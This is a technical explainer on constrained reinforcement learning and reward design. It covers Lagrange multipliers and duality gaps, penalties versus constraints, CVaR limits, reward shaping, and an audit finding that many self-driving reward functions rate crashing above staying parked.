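For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the return of every policy that meets the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. For the robot, the bound is 8 − 0.15λ when λ is below 16.7 and 5 + 0.03λ when λ is between 16.7 and 250, so its lowest value is 5.5, at λ = 16.7. The best policy within the limit also returns 5.5, so the duality gap, which is the difference between these two values, is zero.

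Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the limits with a margin. Altman had earlier shown that the related linear programs have no gap between them when the set of states is countable.

The proof uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies belongs to some third policy, usually one that randomises, whose return and cost are the same weighted average of the original two. So a graph of the best return against the cost limit never falls below a straight line between two of its points. For the robot, the graph rises from 0 at d = 0 to 5 at d = 0.02, and then to 8 at d = 0.2. The slopes of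 these two segments are 250 and 16.7, which are also the limits of the range of fixed penalties for which the detour is best. The multiplier for a given cost limit is the slope of the graph at that point.

The theorem covers every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can come close to any policy, but concede that most networks in use can't. These networks typically output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell curve over actions. A robot that steers this way can't turn left one time in six and right the other five, because a bell curve has only one peak. Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a policy has to meet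 its limit under the worst of a range of transition probabilities. The gap in that example disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value.

Even with no duality gap, training may return a policy that breaks the limit. At λ = 16.7, the short route, the detour and every mixture of the two have the same Lagrangian value, 5.5. An algorithm that maximises this value perfectly may return any of them, including the short route, which has four times the permitted cost.

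Calvo-Fullana and colleagues construct a case where the ties are worse. An agent moves between a central area and two regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible in the centre. The solution is to choose randomly between the two available moves at every step, with equal probability. If the multipliers for both regions are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the centre. If either is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the larger multiplier. When both equal 1, the correct value, every policy gets the same score, so the multipliers don't determine which policy to choose.

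They expect such ties to be common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a CMDP often needs one that does. Whenever randomising is necessary, several policies must score equally under the correct multiplier. The amount of randomising can be small, though. For discounted rewards, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that a problem with M limits requires at most M more actions than a policy with one action per state. For long-run averages, *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011) shows that a blend of at most M + 1 non-random policies is enough, so with a single limit the robot needs to choose randomly between at most two routes, with suitable probabilities.

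One remedy is to save the policies from many rounds of training and pick one at random for each run. This reproduces the five-to-one mixture, but storing so many neural networks is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make λ part of the state. They train one policy on many values of λ, so that it learns what to do at each, and keep updating λ during deployment. λ then records how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. If the policy really is the best one at every λ, the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and the return comes within a small margin of the best possible, but the guarantee doesn't cover shorter periods. The two-route robot would also have to keep measuring its accidents, and a run of safe trips would lower λ until it crossed the hazard again.

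### The argument for constraints over fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that deep learning should treat non-negotiable requirements as constraints instead of approximating them with fixed penalties. Some of their three reasons apply to reinforcement learning better than others, because their worked examples come from outside it.

First, a fixed penalty may be unable to produce the right answer. In the paper's example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is 30°, where cos x is 0.87. A penalty of c changes the task to minimising cos x + c sin x, which is always lowest at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which meets the limit but has the worst possible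 value of cos x. At c = 1, both ends score 1 and 30° scores 1.37, so no value of c gives the 30° solution.

Randomising changes the result if the limit applies to the average. Choosing 0° half the time and 90° the other half gives an average of 0.5 for sin x, which meets the limit, and an average of 0.5 for cos x, which is better than 0.87. A mixture of the two answers that a penalty can produce is therefore better than the one it can't. The same is true in a CMDP with randomising policies, where the zero-gap theorem rules out the kind of failure in the cosine example but doesn't remove the difficulty with ties.

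The failure returns when a policy can't randomise, as with the actors of DDPG and TD3 once the exploration noise is off. Suppose the robot has a third route, which earns 5.2 before penalties and carries a risk of 0.04. Under a limit of 0.05, it is the best single route. But the detour beats it at any P above 10, and the short route beats it at any P below 17.5, so the robot won't choose it under any fixed penalty. The robot won't choose it under the plain multiplier rule either, if it always takes the best route at the current λ.

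Ramirez and colleagues found something similar in the cosine example, where the plain rule either oscillated or got stuck at one end. It reached the solution only with heavy proportional damping, which has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared violation. Replacing a penalty with a constraint is therefore not always enough, because the result also depends on how the constrained problem is solved.

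Their second reason is that a fixed penalty is laborious to tune. The designer can't tell from the coefficient how much harm will result, so they have to train, measure and try again. To make a network use half of its connections, they needed seven training runs with fixed penalties. In a small classification task with a target of 70 percent, none of the penalties in a sweep over six orders of magnitude hit the target, while the multiplier rule hit it with 15 of the 20 learning rates they tried. They admit that a finer sweep might have found a suitable penalty. For the robot, the advantage is clearest when conditions change. If the floor becomes more dangerous, further training can raise λ, but a fixed P stays at the value chosen for the old risks.

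The third reason is accountability, and it applies directly to reinforcement learning. Raising a limit from 0.05 to 0.1 harms per episode is a visible decision to accept more harm. Cutting a penalty from 20 to 15 looks like routine tuning, but it may have a larger effect because it sends the two-route robot through the hazard.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, and that a model that meets a limit in training may still break it in use. They also exempt penalties that apply only to violations from their criticism. Jiang, Mai and colleagues use such a penalty in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. Their agent tracks its total cost during each episode, and the penalty applies only if that total exceeds the limit. In an example with three paths, two of which break the limit, a penalty on violations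 alone needs a weight of 1.1 to make the agent favour the compliant path. An ordinary cost penalty needs 2.6 because it also penalises the cost of that path. They prove that any weight above a finite threshold keeps the average cost within the limit, although the threshold depends on the return available to a policy that never exceeds the limit in any episode.

### Choosing the limit

Someone still has to choose d, and a poor choice can bring back both degenerate policies.

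| Cost limit d | Best policy | Multiplier | Return before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | always the short route | 0 | 8 |
| 0.05 | short route one time in six, otherwise the detour | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.02 | always the detour | 16.7 to 250 | 5 |
| 0.01 | detour half the time, otherwise refuse | 250 | 2.5 |
| 0 | always refuse | 250 or more | 0 |

With a limit of 0.25, even the short route is within the limit, so λ falls to zero and the robot trains as if the hazard did not exist. With a limit of 0.01, it refuses half its trips. The designer would have to set the limit d to exactly 0.02 to get a robot that always takes the detour, which requires knowing the detour's risk. Any fixed penalty between 16.7 and 250 gives the same policy, so in this example the penalty is easier to choose.

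If the limit is zero, the measured cost can never fall below it, so each accident raises λ permanently. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

### Limits on the worst episodes

A constraint on average harm does not distinguish rare disasters from frequent small harms. Suppose one policy causes one harm in every 20 episodes, and another causes 100 harms in one episode out of 2,000 and none in the rest. Both average 0.05 harms per episode, so either both satisfy the constraint or both violate it.

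A limit on average cost also doesn't cap the cost of a typical episode. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-step task where each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. A policy that moves 90 percent of the time meets the limit, with an average cost of 1.8, but 81 percent of its episodes cost 2, which exceeds it.

Jiang and colleagues propose limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 1, it is the ordinary average. For the worst 1 percent of episodes, the policy with single harms has a CVaR of 1 and the policy with rare disasters has a CVaR of 5, so a limit of 2 would allow the first and exclude the second. They also consider a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold but ignores how far the cost exceeds it. For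 example, a rule that at most 1 percent of episodes may contain any harm would exclude the policy with single harms and allow the one with rare disasters.

Yang and colleagues build their limit into SAC. Their cost critic estimates the mean and variance of the future cost, which they assume is normally distributed. CVaR is then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. That multiple is about 1.75 for the worst tenth of episodes and 2.67 for the worst hundredth. The penalty, weighted by the multiplier λ, uses CVaR instead of the mean.

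A bell curve describes rare disasters poorly. For the policy with 100 harms in one episode out of 2,000, it gives an average of about 6 harms in the worst 1 percent of episodes, close to the true 5. But for the worst episode in 2,000, it gives about 8 harms instead of 100. The critic also can't estimate the variance until its data include a disaster, and 1,000 episodes of that policy have a 61 percent chance of containing none.

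CVaR adds little when an episode can contain at most one harm, as with the two-route robot. The worst tenth of detour trips average 0.2 harms, ten times the overall average. Limiting that figure to 0.05 is therefore the same as limiting the overall average to 0.005, which the robot could do only by refusing three trips in four.

### Harm during training

The multiplier λ usually starts at zero, so the robot first trains with no penalty for harm. In the example above, it took the short route for twelve rounds before the penalty was large enough to change its behavior. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but a real machine would cause accidents. Starting with a large λ gives some protection, but it lowered returns in some of the tests by Achiam and colleagues. They add that this protection can fail later, because once λ has come down, the agent may learn a new, more dangerous skill faster than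 λ can rise again.

Their own method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), tries to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Like TRPO, it restricts how far one update can move the policy. Within that range, called the trust region, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is at most d. It predicts the new cost from the current policy's measured cost and the cost advantages of the actions that the new policy would take more often. If no policy within the region meets the limit, CPO can ignore reward for one update and move in the direction that lowers cost fastest. It calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of adjusting a running total that could overshoot.

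CPO comes with a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, it allows an excess of 1.4 harms, or 28 times the robot's limit. CPO did much better than this in the researchers' experiments, but the bound alone would not reassure anyone training a dangerous machine. It also takes the cost estimates as correct. If ten trips along the short route happen to bring no harm, as they do 11 percent of the time, the measured cost is zero and CPO has no reason to leave the route.

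The other methods also depend on cost estimates, but in different ways. Stooke and colleagues update λ from the costs of actual episodes, so accidents raise the penalty regardless of what the cost critic has learned. Yang and colleagues update λ from the cost critic's estimates, so if the critic misses a hazard, λ can fall while the robot is still causing harm.

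## Reward shaping: what it can change and what tests of it found

A penalty for harm, whether fixed or set by a multiplier, gives the robot no signal until harm occurs. To give earlier feedback, designers often use reward shaping, which is extra reward for steps along the way. One mathematical form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A penalty for going near the hazard is more intuitive, but it can change which policy is best, sometimes for the worse.

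### Shaping built from a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping based on a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state. A move from state s to state s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that adding F to a reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

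The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N. After discounting, the robot gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. The same happens at every later state except the last, so only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

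The robot's actions can't change Φ(s₀), because it always starts in s₀. If Φ(s_N) is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The potential therefore has to be zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the last step is worth 100 + 10γ in the first case and 1,000γ in the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

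Under this rule, a robot can receive a positive shaping reward for entering a hazard that ends the episode. Suppose the squares beside the hazard have a potential of −5 and there is no discounting. The robot loses 5 as it approaches and gains 5 when it falls in. The gain only cancels the earlier loss, though it looks like a reward for harm. A designer who removed it would be adding a real penalty of 5.

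Potential-based shaping can't fix a penalty that is too small. For the two-route robot, no potential changes the threshold of 16.7, and at P = 10 the short route beats the detour by 1.2 with or without shaping.

Shaping can give the robot information sooner. Suppose P = 30 and the robot can't turn back once it has chosen a route. Without shaping, the first step earns −0.5 on either route. If each potential is set to the expected return from that point on under the best policy, the potentials are 4.4 at the start, 2.5 after one step of the short route and 4.9 after one step of the detour. The first step then earns −2.4 on the short route and 0 on the detour, so the whole difference between the routes appears in the first reward. A designer who knew these numbers wouldn't need to train the robot, but rough guesses can help too.

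Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential acts as a starting guess about values, which experience then corrects. An algorithm that already has an accurate critic gains little from such a guess. *Reward Shaping* points out that the potential shifts Q and V by the same amount, so the advantages that train the actor don't change.

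Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that if the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to states, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Other added rewards may preserve them in a particular environment, but the designer has to check that they do.

### Penalties for coming close

A proximity penalty charges the robot for every step it spends near the hazard and refunds nothing when it leaves. Suppose the floor also has a narrow passage, six steps long, with a rail that makes harm impossible. Four of its steps run beside the hazard, compared with two on the short route and one on the detour. With P at 30 and a charge of 1 for each step beside the hazard, the returns are:

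| Route | Risk of harm | Expected return | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Narrow passage | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The passage is the best route and the only one without risk, but the proximity penalty makes the robot take the detour, which is longer and more dangerous. This happens whenever the penalty is above about 0.87 per step, and above 4.4 the robot doesn't move at all. A potential of −1 on the penalized squares would keep the passage the best route, because the robot would lose 1 on entering them and get it back on leaving.

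Proximity penalties are useful because they can change which policy is best. If there is no passage and P is only 10, a proximity penalty of more than 1.2 per step makes the detour better than the short route.

A proximity penalty can also create a safety margin. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not see. The "potential" in the title is a penalty that grows as the arm gets closer to a pillar, so the 1999 theorem does not apply. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests. With only a collision penalty, the arm learned to pass 9.6 mm from the surface, and at the largest radius it reached the goal without a collision in 9.5 percent of episodes. With a proximity penalty inside 80 mm, it passed 47.9 mm from the surface and succeeded in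 89.4 percent of episodes at the largest radius.

Hao then tried raising the collision penalty instead, from 0.2 per step to 5 and to 10. At 10, collisions with pillars of the training size fell from 6.5 to 1.0 percent of episodes. But at the largest radius, only one of ten training runs with a penalty of 5 and two of ten with a penalty of 10 succeeded at least half the time, while all thirty runs with the proximity penalty did. This fits the theory, since a path just outside the pillar and a path well clear of it both incur no collision penalty, however large that penalty is.

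With the margin, paths were about 19 percent longer, and the arm missed the goal in 5.7 percent of episodes at the training radius. When Hao doubled the weight of the proximity penalty, three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal. The arm also did not adapt to the larger pillars. It followed the same path as before, and the margin happened to be wide enough. Varying the pillar size in training might also have produced a margin, but Hao didn't do this because the larger sizes had to be new to the arm.

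### An early comparison with corrected actions

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of keeping an agent inside a boundary: DDPG alone, DDPG with a penalty near the boundary, and DDPG with a "safety layer" that corrects the actor's choices. In two of the four tasks, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one or three dimensions, to follow a target that jumped every two seconds. In the other two, it used thrusters to steer a spaceship to a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. It earned 1,000 points on arrival and nothing before then. Crossing the boundary or touching a wall ended the episode.

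The penalty was 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks. The researchers tried six widths for the penalised zone, ran each with ten random seeds, and kept the best width for each task. They found no pattern to which width worked, and with every setting, a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation.

The safety layer uses a small neural network that predicts how an action will change the distance to each boundary over the next step. If the actor's action would bring the agent too close to a boundary, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that would not. The prediction is linear in the action, so if at most one boundary matters at a time, the correction takes only a few arithmetic operations.

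With the layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the four tasks, with any seed, and it also learned fastest. In the ball tasks, shaping gave higher returns and fewer violations than plain DDPG, but the layer gave the highest returns. In the spaceship tasks, neither plain DDPG nor DDPG with shaping learned a reasonable policy, because crashes kept ending episodes before the ship could find its target. The layer let the ship wander until it found the target.

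The record of no violations starts after the layer was trained. To train it, the researchers collected 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and those episodes could end at a boundary.

The evidence against shaping from the spaceship tasks is weaker than it looks. Dalal and colleagues report that shaping made matters worse, with highly negative returns. But the original reward is never negative, so those returns must include the shaping penalty, and they don't show that the ship flew any worse. The researchers also varied the width of the penalty zone near the walls but kept the penalty at 1,000 points, so a single step in the zone cancelled the reward for arriving. A smaller penalty or potential-based shaping might have done better.

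### Two recent designs

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, start the penalty before the agent reaches its cost limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, is a version of PPO. It subtracts η times a function of x, the predicted cost minus the limit:

x if x is zero or more, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x is negative.

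Above the limit, each extra unit of cost subtracts η. Below it, the penalty per unit shrinks to η × exp(x/α), so the agent still gains by lowering its cost, but less and less. Hazra and colleagues wanted to avoid a sudden change at the limit, which they blame for unstable training in earlier methods, without rewarding extreme caution. The penalty rises with cost, not with training time, and η stays fixed, unlike a Lagrange multiplier.

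How gradually the penalty rises depends on the units of cost. Most of the tests had a cost limit of 25. With α at 0.5, the penalty is about 14 percent of η at a cost of 24 and about 2 percent at 23. The two-route robot has a limit of 0.05, and with the same α its penalty never falls below 90 percent of η, so it is practically fixed. With η at 20, the robot would always take the detour.

Many designers would welcome this, but it conflicts with a theorem in the paper, which states that any η at least as large as the correct multiplier gives a solution to the constrained problem. The correct multiplier here is 16.7, and the optimal policy takes the short route one time in six. If η is larger than the multiplier, lowering the cost still improves the objective at the limit, so the policy settles below the limit.

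In tests on three sets of simulated tasks, IP3O had the smallest cost violations overall in two sets and came close to the best in the third. Hazra and colleagues used a different α for each set. In two running tasks, an α of 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. The designer has to choose η and α instead of guessing one penalty.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, apply the idea of penalising danger early to self-driving cars, a field where shaping is common. They object to rewards that penalise only the collision and ignore the risky driving that led to it. Their reward adds a risk penalty at every step, based only on the most threatening vehicle or obstacle. Half of the penalty depends on fixed clearances around the car and half on speed. When the car is following another, the speed-based half depends on how much room it would need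 if it were still accelerating when the one in front braked as hard as possible. When paths cross, that half depends on the time left before a collision.

DQN agents were trained in a driving simulator to cross intersections without traffic lights, then tested at intersections they had not seen. The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk penalty.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with | Off-road exits, without → with | Successes, without → with |
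|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The collision rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points, a relative drop of about two fifths. (The paper's abstract gives the 21-point drop as "21%".) In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 24 points but off-road exits rose by 13, which Abouelazm and colleagues call a necessary trade-off. An agent that has to keep its distance from other cars may well leave the road to do so, even though the reward function penalises this at least as heavily as a collision. They kept the collision penalty the same throughout, so the results don't show whether a larger one would have helped as much.

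Rewards with many shaping terms can also produce a policy that doesn't attempt the task. In *CaRL* (2025), PPO trained in large batches on a detailed driving reward got stuck not driving on many routes. A parked car still collected good rewards for position and orientation, and lost only the reward for speed.

### Starting light and raising the penalty

Like Leahy and colleagues, some designers vary the penalty over time instead of changing its shape. They start with little or no penalty and raise it to its true value on a schedule. A Lagrange multiplier also changes during training, but in response to measured harm. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual reason for a schedule, which is that the robot could learn to stand still if all penalties were in place from the start. The researchers therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor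 that rose slowly from 0 to 1.

The two-route robot shows why this can work. With P at 30 from the start, an untrained robot drifts towards refusing. A robot that has first trained without a penalty takes the short route competently, and that route is still worth 2 when P rises to 30, so refusing never becomes the better option and the robot has time to discover the detour. But if the true penalty is 50, the short route becomes worse than refusing once P passes 40. The robot then has to find the detour while P is between 16.7 and 40, and if P rises through that range too quickly, the policy may go straight from reckless to refusing.

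The clearest evidence in favour comes from Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They trained SAC and TD3 on the task reward alone until progress levelled off, then phased in the other reward terms. On four simulated manipulation tasks, with a quarter of the weight on those terms, the average success rate rose from 62.1 to 97.6 percent. For a mobile robot it rose from 52.4 to 65.8 percent. The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the agent had learned the task first. Because they stored the two kinds of reward separately in the replay buffer, they could rescore old experience whenever the weights changed. With three quarters of the weight on the added terms, however, success on the manipulation tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the schedule.

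The added terms mostly penalised jerky or effortful movement, so they affected the agent's reward at every step. A penalty for rare harm differs because a reckless agent may go many episodes after the switch without incurring it.

Starting with a simpler reward can also teach the wrong habit. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained simulated pedestrians with a simple speeding penalty first and an energy cost later. This order worked best in every scenario except one, where the pedestrians had to cross in front of a moving car. They learned from the simple early reward to dash across before the car arrived, whereas pedestrians trained on the energy cost from the beginning waited or walked behind it. In other scenarios, some agents came to a standstill after the switch, which reward schedules are supposed to prevent. Freitag and colleagues also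 note that an earlier study, *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2024), found reward schedules largely ineffective.

A cost limit can follow a schedule too. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a limit several times higher than the true value and steadily lowers it to the true value, partly because the cost critic's early estimates are unreliable and could penalise the agent for harm it would not cause. If the two-route robot started with a limit of 0.25 instead of 0.05, it could take the short route every time at first. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) raises the penalties for collisions and leaving the road while it fades out the reward for progress.

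*RLVP* (2026) applies penalties early, alongside a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and phases out the penalties once the agent complies. It keeps the outcome reward throughout, because training on penalties alone reduced task success to zero in every run. But once the penalties are gone, the objective no longer favours compliance, so the agent may stop complying if training continues.

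A penalty that rises during training ends with the same objective as a fixed penalty, so it can help only with faults in how the agent learns. If the true penalty is 10, the two-route robot should still take the short route at the end of training.

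## An audit of published reward functions for self-driving cars

In many published reward functions for self-driving cars, the penalty for a crash is too small to make crashing worse than staying parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* by calculating returns, without training any cars. They gathered 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They then chose ten for close study, a selection they describe as arbitrary.

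Only one of the ten papers gave its full reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. For the other nine, the researchers wrote to the authors for the missing details. Their appendix sets out all ten specifications in one format, so readers can repeat the calculations. The journal version (2023) keeps the main figures and adds that all ten reward functions leave out something that matters in driving, such as fuel use or the passengers' experience. The researchers call this judgment highly subjective.

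### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues' simplest numerical test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the second, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, a collision seemed to be impossible). In seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

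The table gives their estimates, without discounting. Several of the tasks run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving in CARLA, 2018 | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
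| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, end to end, 2020 | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | about 2,300 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the appendix prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The researchers' later results follow from −2,342.)

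The researchers had to assume a route length for most of the tasks, usually 1 km, but the length hardly affects the result. In the first row, the car earns 1 point per metre and loses about 2 points in a crash, nearly all for leaving its lane. A car that crashes after more than about two metres therefore scores higher than one that stays parked. In the second row, a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian cancels less than two tenths of a second of driving.

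The sixth row has a different problem, a penalty for idleness so large that raising the penalty for harm does little good. A car that stands still until time runs out loses more than 3,700 points, so crashing would still score higher even with a collision penalty of 3,900.

One of the seven reward functions that failed is for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Without it, six of eight fail. The researchers did not calculate returns for the nine papers they didn't study closely, but from reading those reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

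### From returns to kilometres per collision

The other two reward functions rate parking above a certain crash. But every trip carries some risk, so the researchers also asked how likely a crash has to be before parking gives the higher return. Let S be the return of a completed trip, C the return of a trip that crashes halfway, and I the return of staying parked. If the car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking are equally good when

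I = pS + (1 − p)C, which gives p = (I − C) / (S − C).

The indifference point is then a crash risk of 1 − p. To compare it with human driving, the researchers converted it into distance. For every trip that ends in a crash there are p/(1 − p) completed trips, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route. The distance per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

Suppose a 1 km trip returns 100 if the car completes it and −100 if it crashes, while parking returns 0. Driving and parking then break even at p = 0.5, which means one completed trip for every crash and 1.5 km per collision. A car that crashed slightly less often would score better by driving than by staying parked. The ratio p/(1 − p) equals (I − C)/(S − I), so when parking returns 0, it is the size of the crash return divided by the return of a completed trip. A crash would have to return about −200,000 to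 raise the break-even point to 2,000 km per collision on this route.

For the intersection task, the formula gives a crash risk of about one in six, or 0.11 km per collision. The crowd task is the strictest, at about 25 completed trips per crash, but its route is only 40 metres long, so this is 1.02 km per collision. Under the seven reward functions that failed the first test, driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

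Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates for American drivers. Drivers aged 16–17 have the most collisions per kilometre of any age group, and the researchers multiplied their risk by 37 to estimate the risk for those over the legal alcohol limit. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still score better than a parked car.

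The comparison is rough, as the researchers say. The human figures cover all kinds of road and count only collisions that the police recorded. The car in the crowd task moves at walking pace among pedestrians, so it has far more chances to collide per kilometre than a car on a motorway. Still, these differences would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 2,000.

The researchers also suggest choosing the numbers deliberately by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth a total of $20 to everyone it affects, and death were the only harm, driving would score higher than staying parked only if fewer than about one trip in 580,000 killed someone.

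### Shaping and tuning by trial and error

Some of the points that outweigh a crash come from reward shaping. Knox and colleagues confidently identified shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and considered two more cases arguable. The reward functions gave cars points for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or leaving the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

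Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers in the close study. None of those eight separated the shaping from the reward for desired outcomes or discussed whether the shaping would preserve the best policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of them, the racing paper, reported a side effect: the cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

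The researchers also asked the teams how they had arrived at their reward functions. The eight teams that answered had all used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove well enough.

This procedure can lower a collision penalty. As explained earlier, a two-route robot that comes to harm in half its early attempts learns to refuse to move at any penalty large enough to favour the detour. A designer who lowers the penalty until the robot starts moving therefore gets a robot that takes the short route. The final penalty then reflects how clumsy the robot was early in training and has little to do with how bad the harm is.

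Knox and colleagues say that low collision penalties were one way the teams coped with difficult exploration, although they do not trace how any particular penalty changed. They accept trial and error when a designer is tuning shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, or revising the true reward after watching an agent reveals something about what the designer wants. They object to changing the task definition so that a particular algorithm will do well.

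The auditors knew of no research on the consequences of designing reward functions by trial and error, and some of them later studied those consequences. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92 percent of whom had designed their most recent reward function this way. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid being hungry for as much of the time as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experts chose the algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

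Even in this small world, 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they intended. If the reward for quenched thirst is too high, for example, the agent stands at the water and drinks. Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to judge how good each situation was in isolation, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode. The same mistake might lead a designer to think that −100 for a collision is severe while awarding 60 points for every tenth of a second of driving.

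In addition, 68 percent of the experts had fitted their reward function too closely to their own algorithm or settings. In separate experiments with thousands of reward functions for the same gridworld, the functions' ranking under one algorithm or discount factor poorly predicted their ranking under another. The gridworld had no hazard, so these results are evidence about the design method, not about safety penalties in particular.

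### The objection that the car would stay parked

Knox and colleagues anticipate the objection to their test that, under a realistic penalty, a car that is still learning and crashes often will learn to stay still, like the untrained two-route robot. On this view, a low penalty lets the car gather experience.

They reply that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty low enough for a beginner is too low for a competent driver, so no single number works throughout training, and the definition of a task shouldn't change with the learner's skill. They would keep a realistic penalty as the true objective and help the beginner in other ways, such as a good starting policy or a temporary reduction in the penalty that shrinks to zero during training. They had not tested this and list a demonstration as future work.

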